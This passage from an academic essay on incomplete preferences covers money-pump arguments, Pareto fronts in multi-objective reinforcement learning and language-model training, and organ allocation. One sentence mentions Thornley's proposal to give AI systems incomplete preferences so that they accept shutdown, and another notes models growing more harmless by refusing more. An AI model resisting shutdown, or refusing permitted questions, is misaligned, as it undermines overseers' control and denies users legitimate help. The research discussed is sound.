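The proof starts from the fact that two options cannot each be better than the other. Every pair therefore has a maximal option, so by the third claim no choice between two options is hard. If we start with a single option and add others one at a time, the second claim implies that the choice never becomes hard. That contradicts the first claim, and Jitendranath concludes that we should give up the third, which is Sen's.

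The proof is correct, but it should not worry Sen much. In a transitive ranking every finite set has a maximal option, so the third claim rules out hard choices without the second. The remaining disagreement is about the first claim, which Sen has to reject anyway, so the objection depends on our intuition about Sophie.

That powerful intuition can mean either that Sophie's choice is terrible or that it is unjustified. It is terrible because she loses a child whatever she does, and she may grieve and feel guilty for the rest of her life. But saving one child can still be justified. If refusing to choose means that both children die, she has the strongest possible reason to choose, and it would be cruel to tell her afterwards that she had no justification for saving the child she saved.

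Jitendranath gives a more practical example, in which a doctor is treating patients with COVID-19 at a time when nobody knows of a cure. She can prescribe or withhold a combination of drugs that includes hydroxychloroquine. The evidence that it works is inconclusive, and some studies report fatal heart problems. If she cannot rank either option above the other, both are maximal. Jitendranath argues that she should look for more evidence instead of treating them as equally good.

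This is good advice when the doctor can wait, and it does not conflict with Sen's view, since waiting for the trial results is another option and may be better than prescribing now. If a patient will die before the results arrive, the doctor has to decide without them. Under Bewley's rule, she would not prescribe, and many doctors would probably agree if the drug might kill. But they would agree because they give special weight to harm they cause themselves, and the doctor should state that reason rather than leave it implicit in a rule about the status quo.

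High stakes therefore make it more important to check whether a pair is really unranked before picking. A mistake about a and d affects a whole city for decades, so a few months of study could be worthwhile even with only a small chance of ranking the pair. High stakes also make the method of choosing more important, because residents may accept the result of a public lottery or a vote but resent the same result if an official picked it. Bellanca and Biggeri are right that people often want reasons for a decision that shapes their lives. If the city builds a, it can give its reasons for rejecting c, e and f and explain how it chose among the remaining plans, but it should not tell the supporters of d that a was better.

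## Choosing repeatedly without ending up worse off

Picking freely among unranked plans is safe if the city chooses only once, but repeated choices can leave it worse off. Suppose it has approved a+ (8.5, 5, 5), the version of plan a with half a point more health, and a contractor offers to swap it for d (5, 5, 8). With a minimum weight of 0.2 the two plans are unranked, so the city may accept. The contractor then offers to swap d for a (8, 5, 5). These are also unranked, and the city accepts again. Neither swap was for a lower-ranked plan, yet the city now has a plan that is worse than a+ on health and no better on anything else.

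Philosophers call this kind of sequence a *money pump*, because a trader could keep the difference and start again. In the best-known version, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a little for each swap around the circle. The city's trouble comes from the gap that the small-improvement test revealed, even though its preferences contain no such cycle.

### Does the trap show that a ranking must be complete?

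In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that rationality requires completeness. He accepts only arguments in which the agent knows every offer in advance, because losing to a trader who knows more than you is not irrational. By that standard, the two swaps do little to show that completeness is required. The city could refuse either swap without acting against its ranking, and the contractor might end up only giving the city d for a+.

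Gustafsson therefore constructs a longer sequence, the *Precaution Money Pump*. We can run it on the city with two slightly worse plans, a− (7.5, 5, 5) and d− (5, 5, 7.5). The city holds a+ and knows that the contractor will offer a, then a−, then d, then d−, stopping as soon as it accepts one. If it refuses all four, it keeps a+. The city works backwards from the last offer, a method called *backward induction*:

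1. At the fourth offer, a+ and d− are unranked, so the city might end up with either.
2. At the third offer, it can have d for certain. Refusing might leave it with d−, which is worse than d, and cannot bring it anything better than d. A cautious city accepts.
3. At the second offer, the choice is therefore between a− and d. These are unranked, so it might take either.
4. At the first offer, it can have a for certain. Refusing might leave it with a−, which is worse than a, or with d, which is not better. A cautious city accepts.

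So the city gives up a+ for a, when it could have kept a+ by saying no four times.

The argument needs more than an incomplete ranking. Gustafsson lists ten premises, which amount to the following:

- When two options are unranked, a slightly worse version of either can still be unranked against the other.
- An agent that knows all the offers should not pay for what it could have kept for free.
- It uses backward induction.
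- It follows the rule of *precaution* in steps 2 and 4, which avoids a later choice that could turn out worse than a sure option and could not turn out better.
- What is rational at each point depends only on the options still within reach. Gustafsson calls this *separability*.
- The four offers are possible, and preferences that force a mistake in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

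Gustafsson derives precaution from separability and three other premises. If the city makes both swaps in the original trap, at least one must have been a mistake. Under separability, the second was not a mistake, because a+ was no longer available and a is not worse than d, so the first must have been. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson held that the first swap is irrational only if the city goes on to make the second. He now thinks that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what someone does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the city stops at d.

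That conclusion is hard to accept, because a city that swaps a+ for d has lost nothing by its own ranking and is free to stop there. The argument does show that an agent with gaps in its ranking needs a further rule to avoid ending up worse off, but with such a rule it need not fill the gaps. The economist Michael Mandler defended incomplete preferences on similar grounds in 2005, arguing that people who keep what they have unless something better comes along can make choices that look intransitive without trading themselves into a worse position.

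### Memory and planning

The simplest repair is for the agent to remember which options it has turned down. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once the city has swapped a+ for d, it has turned down a+, so it refuses a and keeps d. The rule also protects the city in the four offers, because refusing a rules out a− at the second offer and refusing d rules out d− at the fourth. A city that knows it will follow the rule can refuse a without risking a worse outcome, so it can keep a+.

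Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that "better than" is transitive and the agent knows the offers in advance and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule excluded x because x was worse than something the agent had turned down, and the only alternative, y, was worse than x. By transitivity, y would also be worse than what the agent had turned down. The agent would have foreseen that this path led only to worse options and would not have taken it.

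Without foresight, the rule can exclude every remaining option. If the city swaps a+ for d, and d then becomes unavailable so that only a and c remain, the rule excludes both because a+ dominates them, even though the city should obviously take a. Transitivity may also fail, at least for people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incompleteness and intransitivity appear together in its data on choice under uncertainty.

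Gustafsson objects that turned-down options are sunk costs. Once a+ is out of reach, he sees no reason why it should affect the choice between d and a. He grants that a requirement to follow a plan unless one prefers to depart from it would block his argument, but he does not think departing would be irrational. He may be right about what rationality requires, but that matters less to someone designing a system for the city. Attending to sunk costs is a fallacy when it makes people choose the worse of their remaining options. Here neither remaining option is worse, so using a+ to choose between them does the city no harm and prevents a sure loss.

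Remembering rejected options does not help when the better option is still to come. Suppose the city holds a and knows that it could swap a for d and then d for a+. The memory rule lets it keep a, because it has never turned down a+, even though it could have had a+. To avoid this mistake, the city has to compare whole sequences of trades. Thornley's broader *Caprice Rule*, which he sets out in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's work below, excludes a sequence if another available sequence does at least as well on every admissible evaluation and better on at least one. The agent picks arbitrarily among the rest. The rule therefore excludes keeping a, and the city may end up with d or a+.

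A plan protects the city only if the city carries it out. If the city intends to stop at d but reconsiders after the first swap, comparing only the options still open, it ranks neither d nor a above the other and may choose a. Under the philosopher Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, an agent avoids this by choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) identifies the main difficulty as psychological, because a resolute person may have to do something that now seems worse than the alternative. That difficulty is much smaller for the city, which only has to choose d over a when it ranks neither above the other. The paper also notes that each choice then depends on earlier parts of the decision tree, so an agent cannot solve the problem simply by working backwards.

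The table shows where each rule can lead. Ending up with a is the mistake in both columns.

| Rule | Holds a+, can swap for d, then a | Holds a, can swap for d, then a+ |
|---|---|---|
| Pick freely at each step | a+, d or a | a, d or a+ |
| Keep what you have unless the offer is better | a+ | a |
| Remember what you turned down | a+ or d | a, d or a+ |
| Plan afresh at each step | a+, d or a | d or a+ |
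| Plan once and keep to it | a+ or d | d or a+ |
| Plan afresh and remember | a+ or d | d or a+ |

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the last rule in the table works in general. He calls his version *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each step, the agent finds the acceptable plans among those still open, then picks any that no other plan in that group beat at an earlier step. For a transitive ranking like the city's, "acceptable" means maximal.

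Petersen distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if they never even allow it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The first is easy to achieve. If the agent knows what each choice leads to, Suzumura consistency is enough, even for an agent that never looks ahead. (This does not contradict Gustafsson, whose four offers force the city's hand only if it accepts precaution.) The second is what the city needs, and Dynamic Strong Maximality guarantees it under these conditions:

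- The ranking is Suzumura consistent and does not change along the way.
- The agent knows the decision tree, which contains finitely many plans.
- If outcomes are uncertain, the agent has precise probabilities and compares plans by their expected value under every admissible evaluation.
- If the agent simply plans afresh at each step, the probability of an event does not depend on what it intends to do afterwards.

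An agent that uses backward induction, working through each possible way of resolving an unranked choice, does not need the last condition, but it must still remember earlier comparisons. Petersen shows that backward induction with the ordinary version of the rule, which ignores those comparisons, can allow a sure loss.

### A contract that fills the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that even if an agent with an incomplete ranking can avoid being exploited, it can do better by completing the ranking. They model such an agent as a committee whose members each have a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can miss a route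 from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, because John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second.

Their solution is a contract in which each member gives up one veto, with probabilities chosen so that neither loses overall. Suppose a committee has two members. One gives health a weight of 0.6, the other gives mobility 0.6, and both give the remaining dimensions 0.2 each. The city has a one-third chance of starting with a and being offered d, and a two-thirds chance of starting with d and being offered a+. With both vetoes in place, the city keeps the option it starts with, so it has a one-third chance of ending up with a and a two-thirds chance of ending up with d.

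Before they know which case will arise, the members sign a contract. The health member will let the city swap a for d. In return, the mobility member tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, will let the city swap d for a+.

| | Chance of a | Chance of d | Chance of a+ | Health member's expected score | Mobility member's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.40 |
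| Contract with a coin toss | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 6.10 | 6.43 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 6.60 | 6.07 |

The contract leaves the chance of d unchanged and turns every a into a+, so both members gain. Without the coin, the mobility member would lose. As long as both offers are possible, some choice of probabilities always keeps the chance of d the same, because one concession makes d more likely and the other makes it less likely.

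After heads, the city has a complete ranking, with a+ above d and d above a. After tails, it ranks both a+ and d above a and will not swap either for the other, so it acts as if they were tied. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps are unstable, because an agent with them gains by making commitments until it acts as if it maximises a single score. They present this as a sketch rather than a rigorous proof. It assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely and look ahead when signing the contract but not when trading.

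Thornley replies that the contract is an improvement only over the veto rule. Under the Caprice Rule, an agent that can see the route from a through d to a+ will take the first step without a contract. A short-sighted agent will miss a+ but never find out, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. At most, a far-sighted designer would have a reason to change them on its behalf.

He adds that committing may not help even then. Suppose a short-sighted city must choose between a and d. In half of all cases, choosing d would lead to an offer of a+, and in the other half, choosing a would lead to an offer of d+ (5, 5, 8.5). If the city picks a with probability p, its chance of missing a better version of what it picked is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the first case has probability 0.6 instead, always choosing d lowers that chance to 0.4, while foresight lowers it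 to zero.

Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which trades will come up. Thornley responds by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. If choosing d brings a 50% chance of being offered a+, which the city would accept, then choosing d is equivalent to a lottery with an even chance of a+ or d. This lottery has expected scores of (6.75, 5, 6.5) and is unranked against a, so neither choosing a nor choosing d is a mistake.

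That works once the city knows where it is starting from, but it does not always prevent the loss that the committee's contract avoids. If the city waits until it holds a or d, it can refuse every swap without breaking the Caprice Rule. The rule forbids that policy if the city plans for both cases beforehand, because refusing every swap does worse than the contract for both members. A city that plans early enough therefore avoids the loss, but it has to make much the same commitments as it would under the contract.

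### Does the agent end up acting as if its ranking were complete?

Memory has a similar effect. After swapping a+ for d, the city will always refuse a, and an observer might reasonably conclude that it ranks d above a. Thornley accepts that an agent following the Caprice Rule moves towards complete preferences as it makes more decisions, but thinks it may take a very long time to get there, or may never get there.

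Petersen replies that we should distinguish what an agent does from what it was permitted to do. If a mule cannot rank hay against water and sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its preferences also permitted it to go to the water. Wentworth objects that this only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the first step, because the agent picks one of several plans and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan.

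Suppose one district must choose between a and d−, and another between a− and d. Both pairs are unranked, so either option is acceptable in each district. If the first district takes d− and the second takes a−, their scores add up to (12.5, 10, 12.5), whereas a and d would give (13, 10, 13). The city loses half a point of both health and mobility because one district gives up three points of health for 2.5 of mobility, while the other gives up three points of mobility for 2.5 of health.

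The city can avoid this by making the two choices together, and its choices will then fit a single exchange rate. In general, when an agent compares plans by expected scores and can also randomise, any plan that no other plan beats ranks first under at least one admissible weighting. Wentworth is therefore right about decisions that an agent plans as a whole. But usually more than one weighting fits. Choosing a and d in the two districts is consistent with any rate at which a point of health is worth between 5/6 and 6/5 points of mobility. This range is much narrower than the original one, which ran from 1/3 to 3, and the city could have chosen a different part of the original range.

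Petersen also considers choices that the agent did not foresee, assuming that chance plays no part. If the decision tree grows without adding new outcomes, the agent's choice among the outcomes it originally found acceptable stays arbitrary. If new outcomes appear, memory can force the agent to choose one unranked option over another, but Petersen proves a limit on this for options that divide into classes, where any two in the same class are ranked or tied and any two in different classes are unranked. The agent's choice then stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes.

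This limit does not cover the city, because its plans do not divide into such classes. Plans a and d both rank above e, so e would have to share a class with each of them, but a and d are unranked against each other and so cannot share a class. Under a weaker result that does apply, the choice among mutually unranked options stays arbitrary if no option the agent has encountered is better than any of them.

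How much this matters depends on why someone wanted an incomplete ranking. If the city only wanted to avoid judgements it could not justify, it loses nothing by picking d and sticking with it. But Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they accept being shut down, and for that purpose how a system behaves after picking a plan matters at least as much as which plans it was allowed to pick.

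### Choosing between sealed options

In Caspar Hare's puzzle of *opaque sweetening*, the city no longer knows which plan it is choosing. Suppose an official tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes will contain plan a and which plan d. A regional fund then improves the plan in the left envelope by half a point, on health if it is a and on mobility if it is d. The city must choose an envelope without opening either.

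The left envelope has an even chance of containing a+ or d+, and the right an even chance of containing a or d. Their expected scores are (6.75, 5, 6.75) and (6.5, 5, 6.5), so the left is better under every weighting. But if the left envelope contains a+, the right contains d, and if the left contains d+, the right contains a. The two plans are unranked in both cases, so the city knows that it would not rank the left plan higher if it could see both.

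Hare concluded that we should take the improved option, and repeating the choice strengthens the case for this. Suppose 100 districts face the same choice, each with its own coin toss, and the city adds up their scores. Always choosing left then has about an 87% chance of giving a better total under every admissible weighting. With 1,000 districts, a better total is almost certain. If the city instead chose at random each time, because it would never have ranked the two plans if it had seen them, it would very probably lose health and mobility and gain nothing in return. The long-run argument is weaker for a single choice, where someone who cares only about how the actual plans compare could reasonably take either envelope.

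Comparing lotteries by their expected scores can violate *Negative Dominance*, a principle Lederman (2023) proposes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The envelopes satisfy the principle because a+ is better than a. The earlier comparison between plan g and an equal lottery among a, b and d violates it, because the lottery's expected scores dominate g's even though none of the three plans ranks above g.

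Lederman proves that with a rich enough set of outcomes, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both Negative Dominance and *Independence*, the usual requirement that mixing two options with the same third option never changes their order. He develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence. This theory would let the city choose g over the lottery. But Petersen's guarantee under uncertainty relies on expected values, so the city would need a new proof that a series of choices could not leave it worse off.

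Completing the ranking does not automatically solve the problem either. The worst-case rule fills every gap, but when probabilities are uncertain, it can lead to *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for bets with known odds. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show that ambiguity-averse agents are vulnerable to money pumps even if their preferences are complete. Suppose the city would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on an untested bus system working, and would rather bet on tails than on the system failing. It is about to learn whether the two results match (heads and success, or tails and failure).

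If they match, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on success does, so the city no longer prefers heads to success, or tails to failure. If they do not match, a bet on success wins exactly when a bet on tails does, and a bet on failure wins exactly when a bet on heads does. The city must then find tails at least as good as heads, and so no longer prefer heads to success, or find heads at least as good as tails, and so no longer prefer tails to failure. It therefore has at least one preference that it knows it will lose whatever it learns. Elga and Gustafsson show how a trader can use this to make the city give up something it could have kept for free, and gain nothing in return.

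## Using Pareto fronts in AI systems

The rules that protected the city from a bad series of swaps compare whole plans instead of single choices. Programs that plan or learn with several objectives do the same. They score each way of behaving on every objective, then apply the dominance test to these lists of scores.

### Policies and their scores

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring high rewards. Researchers usually model its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in every state. If each action brings a list of rewards r instead of one number, the value of a policy π is a list of expected totals over n steps:

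V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

Dominance and the Pareto front work as before, with these expected totals in place of the plans' scores.

Suppose the city gives the stallholder's hill town a minibus. In the morning it can take patients to a clinic, which brings 3 for health and 0 for mobility, written (3, 0), or carry commuters, which brings (0, 2). In the afternoon the road is equally likely to be dry or flooded. If the road is dry, a clinic run brings (4, 1), a commuter run (1, 4) and a shortened service (1, 1). If it is flooded, only one short route is open, which brings (2, 1).

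An ordinary planning algorithm works backwards and keeps the best score for each state. To compute the front, it keeps a set of undominated lists instead:

1. On a dry afternoon, it discards the shortened service, which the clinic run dominates, and keeps (4, 1) and (1, 4). On a flooded afternoon, it keeps (2, 1).
2. It averages each list for a dry afternoon with the list for a flooded one, which gives (3, 1) and (1.5, 2.5).
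3. It adds each morning reward to both averages, which gives four totals.
4. It discards any total that another dominates. Here all four survive.

| Morning | Dry afternoon | Total if dry | Total if flooded | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Clinic | (7, 1) | (5, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Clinic | Commuters | (4, 4) | (5, 1) | (4.5, 2.5) |
| Commuters | Clinic | (4, 3) | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Commuters | Commuters | (1, 6) | (2, 3) | (1.5, 4.5) |

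The algorithm can safely discard the shortened service early, because adding the same rewards to two lists, or averaging both with the same third list, never reverses dominance. The sets of remaining lists can still become huge. If an action can lead to either of two states and the algorithm has kept ten lists for each, it has to consider 100 combinations. More objectives make the front even larger, so programs usually compute only part of it.

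### What weighted sums miss

The simplest shortcut is to choose weights, use them to combine each list of rewards into one number, run an ordinary algorithm, and repeat with other weights. In the minibus example, the highest-scoring plan is two clinic runs if the weight on health is above 0.5, a clinic run followed by a commuter run if it is between 0.4 and 0.5, and two commuter runs if it is below 0.4.

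The policy "commuters in the morning, clinic in the afternoon" has a total of (3, 3). No other policy in the table dominates it, but it never wins, for the same reason as plan g. Tossing a coin between the second and fourth policies in the table gives an expected total of (3, 3.5), which dominates (3, 3), so at least one of those two policies must do better under any weighting that puts some weight on mobility.

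Missing this policy matters little if the town accepts coin tosses and cares only about long-run averages. The front then consists of the straight lines joining the other three policies, and every point on it is optimal under some weighting. A weighted sum still can't pick out one particular mixture, because any weighting that makes it optimal scores every mixture on the same line equally. But the town may care about individual days, and the policy that weighted sums miss is the only one that brings at least 2 points each of health and mobility every day, whatever the weather.

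Other methods can find it, such as maximising expected health among the four policies subject to expected mobility of at least 3. Weighted sums are easier to optimise because the best action now never depends on the rewards already collected. If the town sets a daily minimum, the best action can depend on those earlier rewards. To get at least 2 points each of health and mobility on a dry day, the bus has to carry commuters after a clinic morning and patients after a commuter morning, so the program has to remember what the bus did earlier.

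### One model for any weighting

Training a large model separately for every weighting takes a lot of computation. A *weight-conditioned* model avoids this by taking the weights as part of its input. In each round of training, the program draws a weighting, gives it to the model, lets the model act, and scores the result on each objective. It then takes the weighted sum of the scores and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely under that weighting. After training, a user can change the weights without retraining the model.

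The quality of such a model depends on which weightings it was trained on. If training rarely covers a difficult trade-off, the model will handle it badly, and a user who asks for it will get a dominated result. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) addresses this with MAESTRO, which puts the desired trade-off into a language model's prompt and chooses the training weightings adversarially instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. The paper tests MAESTRO with up to three objectives on a summarisation task and two collections of human judgements about chatbot answers. On most tasks it produced the best front of the methods compared, in a single training run and with the least training compute. Its lead was largest in the difficult regions that a fixed distribution rarely covers.

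### Language models with several objectives

The objectives in this work are usually two or three qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness or humour. They conflict when, for example, a model becomes more harmless by refusing more questions, which makes it less helpful.

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. With fixed weights, a step that raises the weighted total may lower one objective even before the model reaches the Pareto front, when a different step would raise both. For example, a model might have two parameters, with helpfulness rising fastest in the direction (4, 0) and harmlessness in the direction (−1, 1). With equal weights, training moves along the sum of these directions, (3, 1), which makes the model less harmless. Moving along (1, 2) would improve both.

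Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that their method reaches a *Pareto-critical* point, where no small change to the model improves every objective, while respecting the weights a user has set. Such a point isn't necessarily on the Pareto front, since a larger change might still improve every objective. In tests on summarisation and safety with models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, the method achieved better trade-offs than earlier ones.

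A model that accepts any weighting has a continuous range of trade-offs, so researchers measure how much its front covers instead of counting the options on it. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) trains models for harmlessness, humour and helpfulness and reports several such measures, including *hypervolume*, the size of the region that the front dominates. In a separate test with two objectives, the model's outputs shifted steadily as the weights moved from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1).

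Hypervolume is a single score, with the usual drawbacks. Two options at (8, 5) and (5, 8) dominate an area of 55, measured from (0, 0). Adding a balanced option at (6, 6) raises this only to 56. A method that misses every balanced answer could therefore score almost as well as one that finds them, even if most users want balance.

The front also depends on how people train the model. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that most methods only move a model along a fixed front. Its method, MORA, finds training questions that exercise a single objective and rewrites them so that a good answer has to meet several. Training for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness one after another improved individual objectives by 5% to 12.4%, with the most striking gains in harmlessness. Training for all three at once raised the overall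 reward by 4.6% on average. If a developer says that a model can't become safer without becoming less useful, the limit may therefore come from the training data rather than from a necessary trade-off.

### Who makes the final choice

A Pareto front does not select a policy, so a system that uses one needs another step before it can act. One option is to fix the weights beforehand. According to Wang (2025) in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, self-driving cars usually work this way. At each moment, the software scores several possible paths by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios. The car can always choose a path, but Wang points out that nobody claims these weights are a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk between people.

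An AI system can also learn the weights by asking people questions, provided they can answer them. Suppose the city's system has narrowed the plans to a, b and d, using a minimum weight of 0.2. It asks the committee whether a point of health is worth more than a point of mobility. If so, a ranks above d. If the committee adds that health counts for at least as much as education, a ranks above b as well. Each answer rules out the admissible weights that are inconsistent with it, so the system can stop once one plan is left, usually long before it knows the exact weights.

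The remaining possibility is to show people the Pareto front and let them choose. This leaves the value judgement with the people responsible for it, but it is too slow for a self-driving car. It also gives them little help in understanding their choice because, as Wang argues, a front cannot distinguish equally good options from incomparable ones.

### Livers and lungs

Organ allocation in the United States is a good example of the last approach. When a donor dies, somebody has to decide how far the liver may travel. Offering it over a wide area helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and can damage the organ.

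Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven kinds of rule. One divides the country into districts. Four draw circles around the donor's hospital, with different ways of setting their size and of ordering patients by urgency. The other two rank patients by a continuous score, with one of them rounding distances to the nearest 50 nautical miles:

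score = medical urgency − λ × distance

The usual urgency score, MELD, runs from 6 to 40. If λ is 0.01, a patient 500 miles farther away needs a MELD score 5 points higher for the same priority. If λ is zero, distance does not matter and the sickest patient in the country comes first. The team produced hundreds of rules by varying settings like λ. For comparison, they also simulated other policies, including the 11-region policy then in force and earlier proposals for four or eight districts.

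The team ran each rule 20 times on patient and organ records from 2010 and 2011. They counted transplants and deaths on the waiting list, after removal from it and after transplant. They also recorded how far and how long organs travelled, and the share that went by air. To measure fairness, they calculated how much the typical urgency score at transplant varied between areas. A high variance means patients in some places must become much sicker before they receive a liver.

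The researchers could then eliminate any rule that another rule dominated on these outcomes. They plotted the rest as trade-off curves and, in Wang's account, left the choice among them to the policy community. They did not have to weigh deaths against distance or fairness to get this far. The incomplete ordering applies only to the choice of rule, which people have time to argue about. Once chosen, a rule ranks all the patients for every organ, which gives a hospital the quick answer it needs when a liver arrives.

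Eliminating dominated rules is only as reliable as the simulator used to compare them. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* explains that LSAM, the standard simulator, uses data from when organs were shared less widely to predict whether hospitals will accept an organ. Its predictions may therefore be wrong for rules that send organs much farther, and a rule that looks dominated might do well in practice.

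Bertsimas and colleagues also found that better measurement could matter as much as the choice of rule. In simulations that kept the 11 regions unchanged, an average of 418 fewer patients died each year when MELD was replaced with a machine-learning prediction of which patients would die or become too ill for a transplant within three months. As with MORA, the largest gains may come from moving the front instead of choosing a different point on it.

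*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, describes how several of the same researchers later helped to redesign lung allocation. Patients now receive a weighted sum of points for urgency, expected survival after a transplant, ease of delivering the organ, biological disadvantages such as a rare blood type, and being a child or a previous living donor. Most people agreed on what should count, but the weights were contentious.

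Earlier committees had chosen weights by trial and error, and the redesign of kidney allocation took a decade and required simulating more than 30 options. For lungs, the team trained a model to predict the simulator's results, so that committee members could specify an outcome and see almost immediately which weights came closest to producing it. The committee published its proposal for comment in August 2021, and the rule took effect on 9 March 2023. The team's simulations suggest that the rule prevents 62 deaths a year on the waiting list, a reduction of about 20%. An independent simulation estimates that it prevents 87, a reduction of 40%. These figures imply different baselines under the old policy, about 310 deaths a year in the team's simulations and about 220 in the independent one.

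This seems a better way to set weights than debating them in the abstract, because people can judge the consequences of a weight more easily than the weight itself. This approach also gives the analysts some influence. For delivery and children's priority, the committee's proposal used values that Papalexopoulos and colleagues had identified as critical points on the curves, and a different way of presenting the front might have drawn attention to other values.

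### Planning with partially ordered goals

In these examples, people know which direction is better on each objective but not how to trade one against another. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, start with a set of goals that a person has only partially ordered. Their example is Bob, who has a bee robot to pollinate his tulips, daisies and orchids. He distinguishes four outcomes:

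- **Best:** tulips first, then at least one other kind.
- **Pair:** two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids.
- **Tulips:** tulips only.
- **Worst:** daisies only, orchids only or nothing.

Bob ranks *pair* and *tulips* between the best and worst outcomes but does not rank them against each other. No policy guarantees the best outcome, because rain and a wandering bird can delay the robot. The planner therefore has to compare probability distributions over outcomes, using an ordering that covers only the outcomes themselves.

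The construction begins with an *automaton* that tracks which flowers the robot has pollinated and in what order. The planner combines this record with the robot's position, battery level and surroundings, so that each state contains everything relevant to Bob's goals. The planner then turns Bob's ordering into a list of probabilities to maximise and looks for an undominated policy. Rahmani and colleagues consider three versions of the list.

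| Version | Probabilities to maximise |
|---|---|
| Weak | Best; best or pair; best or tulips |
| Strong | Best; best or pair; best or tulips; anything but worst |
| Weak* | Best or pair; best or tulips; anything but worst |

They prove that if a policy is on the Pareto front for one of these lists, no other policy ranks above it in the corresponding ordering. An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022), proves the converse for the weak version, so a search limited to the front misses no undominated policy.

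The weak, weak*, and strong versions can rank the same two policies differently. Suppose one policy gives an even chance of *best* or *worst*, and another gives an even chance of *pair* or *tulips*. The weak version ranks the gamble higher, because under its test the policies differ only in the chance of *best*. The weak* version ranks the safe policy higher, because under its test they differ only in the chance of avoiding *worst*. The strong version leaves them unranked, which seems right, since Bob has not revealed how he feels about risk. It ranks fewer policies than the other versions because it ranks one above another only if everyone who accepts Bob's ordering of outcomes would agree. Hussain and colleagues applied the same test to European countries.

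In the experiment, the robot had enough charge for 12 steps. The researchers drew 1,000 random weightings for each version and computed the best policy for each weighting. As the theorem predicts, none of the resulting policies dominated another. The table shows three of them for the weak version, with the weights in the order given above.

| Weights | Best | Pair | Tulips | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
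| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 6.8% | 80.6% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.207, 0.484, 0.309 | 20.1% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 23.9% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 0.9% |

The best outcome takes all 12 steps, so even policies that favour it reach it less than a quarter of the time. The ordering keeps the robot from wasting its chances, but what Bob's garden looks like still depends heavily on weights he didn't choose. The reliability of the robot's movements can change the result just as much. With equal weights, the chance of *pair* was 5.3% when the robot always moved as intended and 82.1% when it did so only 70% of the time.

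A planner can also work without weights. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Incomplete Preferences over Reachability Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) gives an example in which one action is certain to achieve a modest goal, while another leads to one of two better goals, with chance determining which. Similarly, suppose the city could either have plan e for certain or let chance decide between a and d. A planner that looks for a single goal it can guarantee would choose e, although a and d both rank above it.

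Kulkarni and Fu's planner avoids this mistake by looking for moves that improve the best outcome it can guarantee and ruling out moves that worsen it. They tested it on a simulated robot that collects items on a five-by-five grid, where some cells are slippery and picking up one item makes better ones available. At one point the robot can pursue either of two items, neither ranked above the other, and the computed strategy permits either choice. From 98 of the 3,600 states the robot can guarantee at least two improvements, and from 167 it has some chance of two.

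However, the safety check compares each state only with the next, so it can miss a decline over two steps. Suppose chance can take options away. With an ordering like the city's, the robot could move from a state where it can secure a+ to one where it can secure only d, and then to one where it can secure only a. Neither step fails the check, even though a is worse than a+. If the robot remembered its earlier options, as in the city's swaps, it would avoid this.

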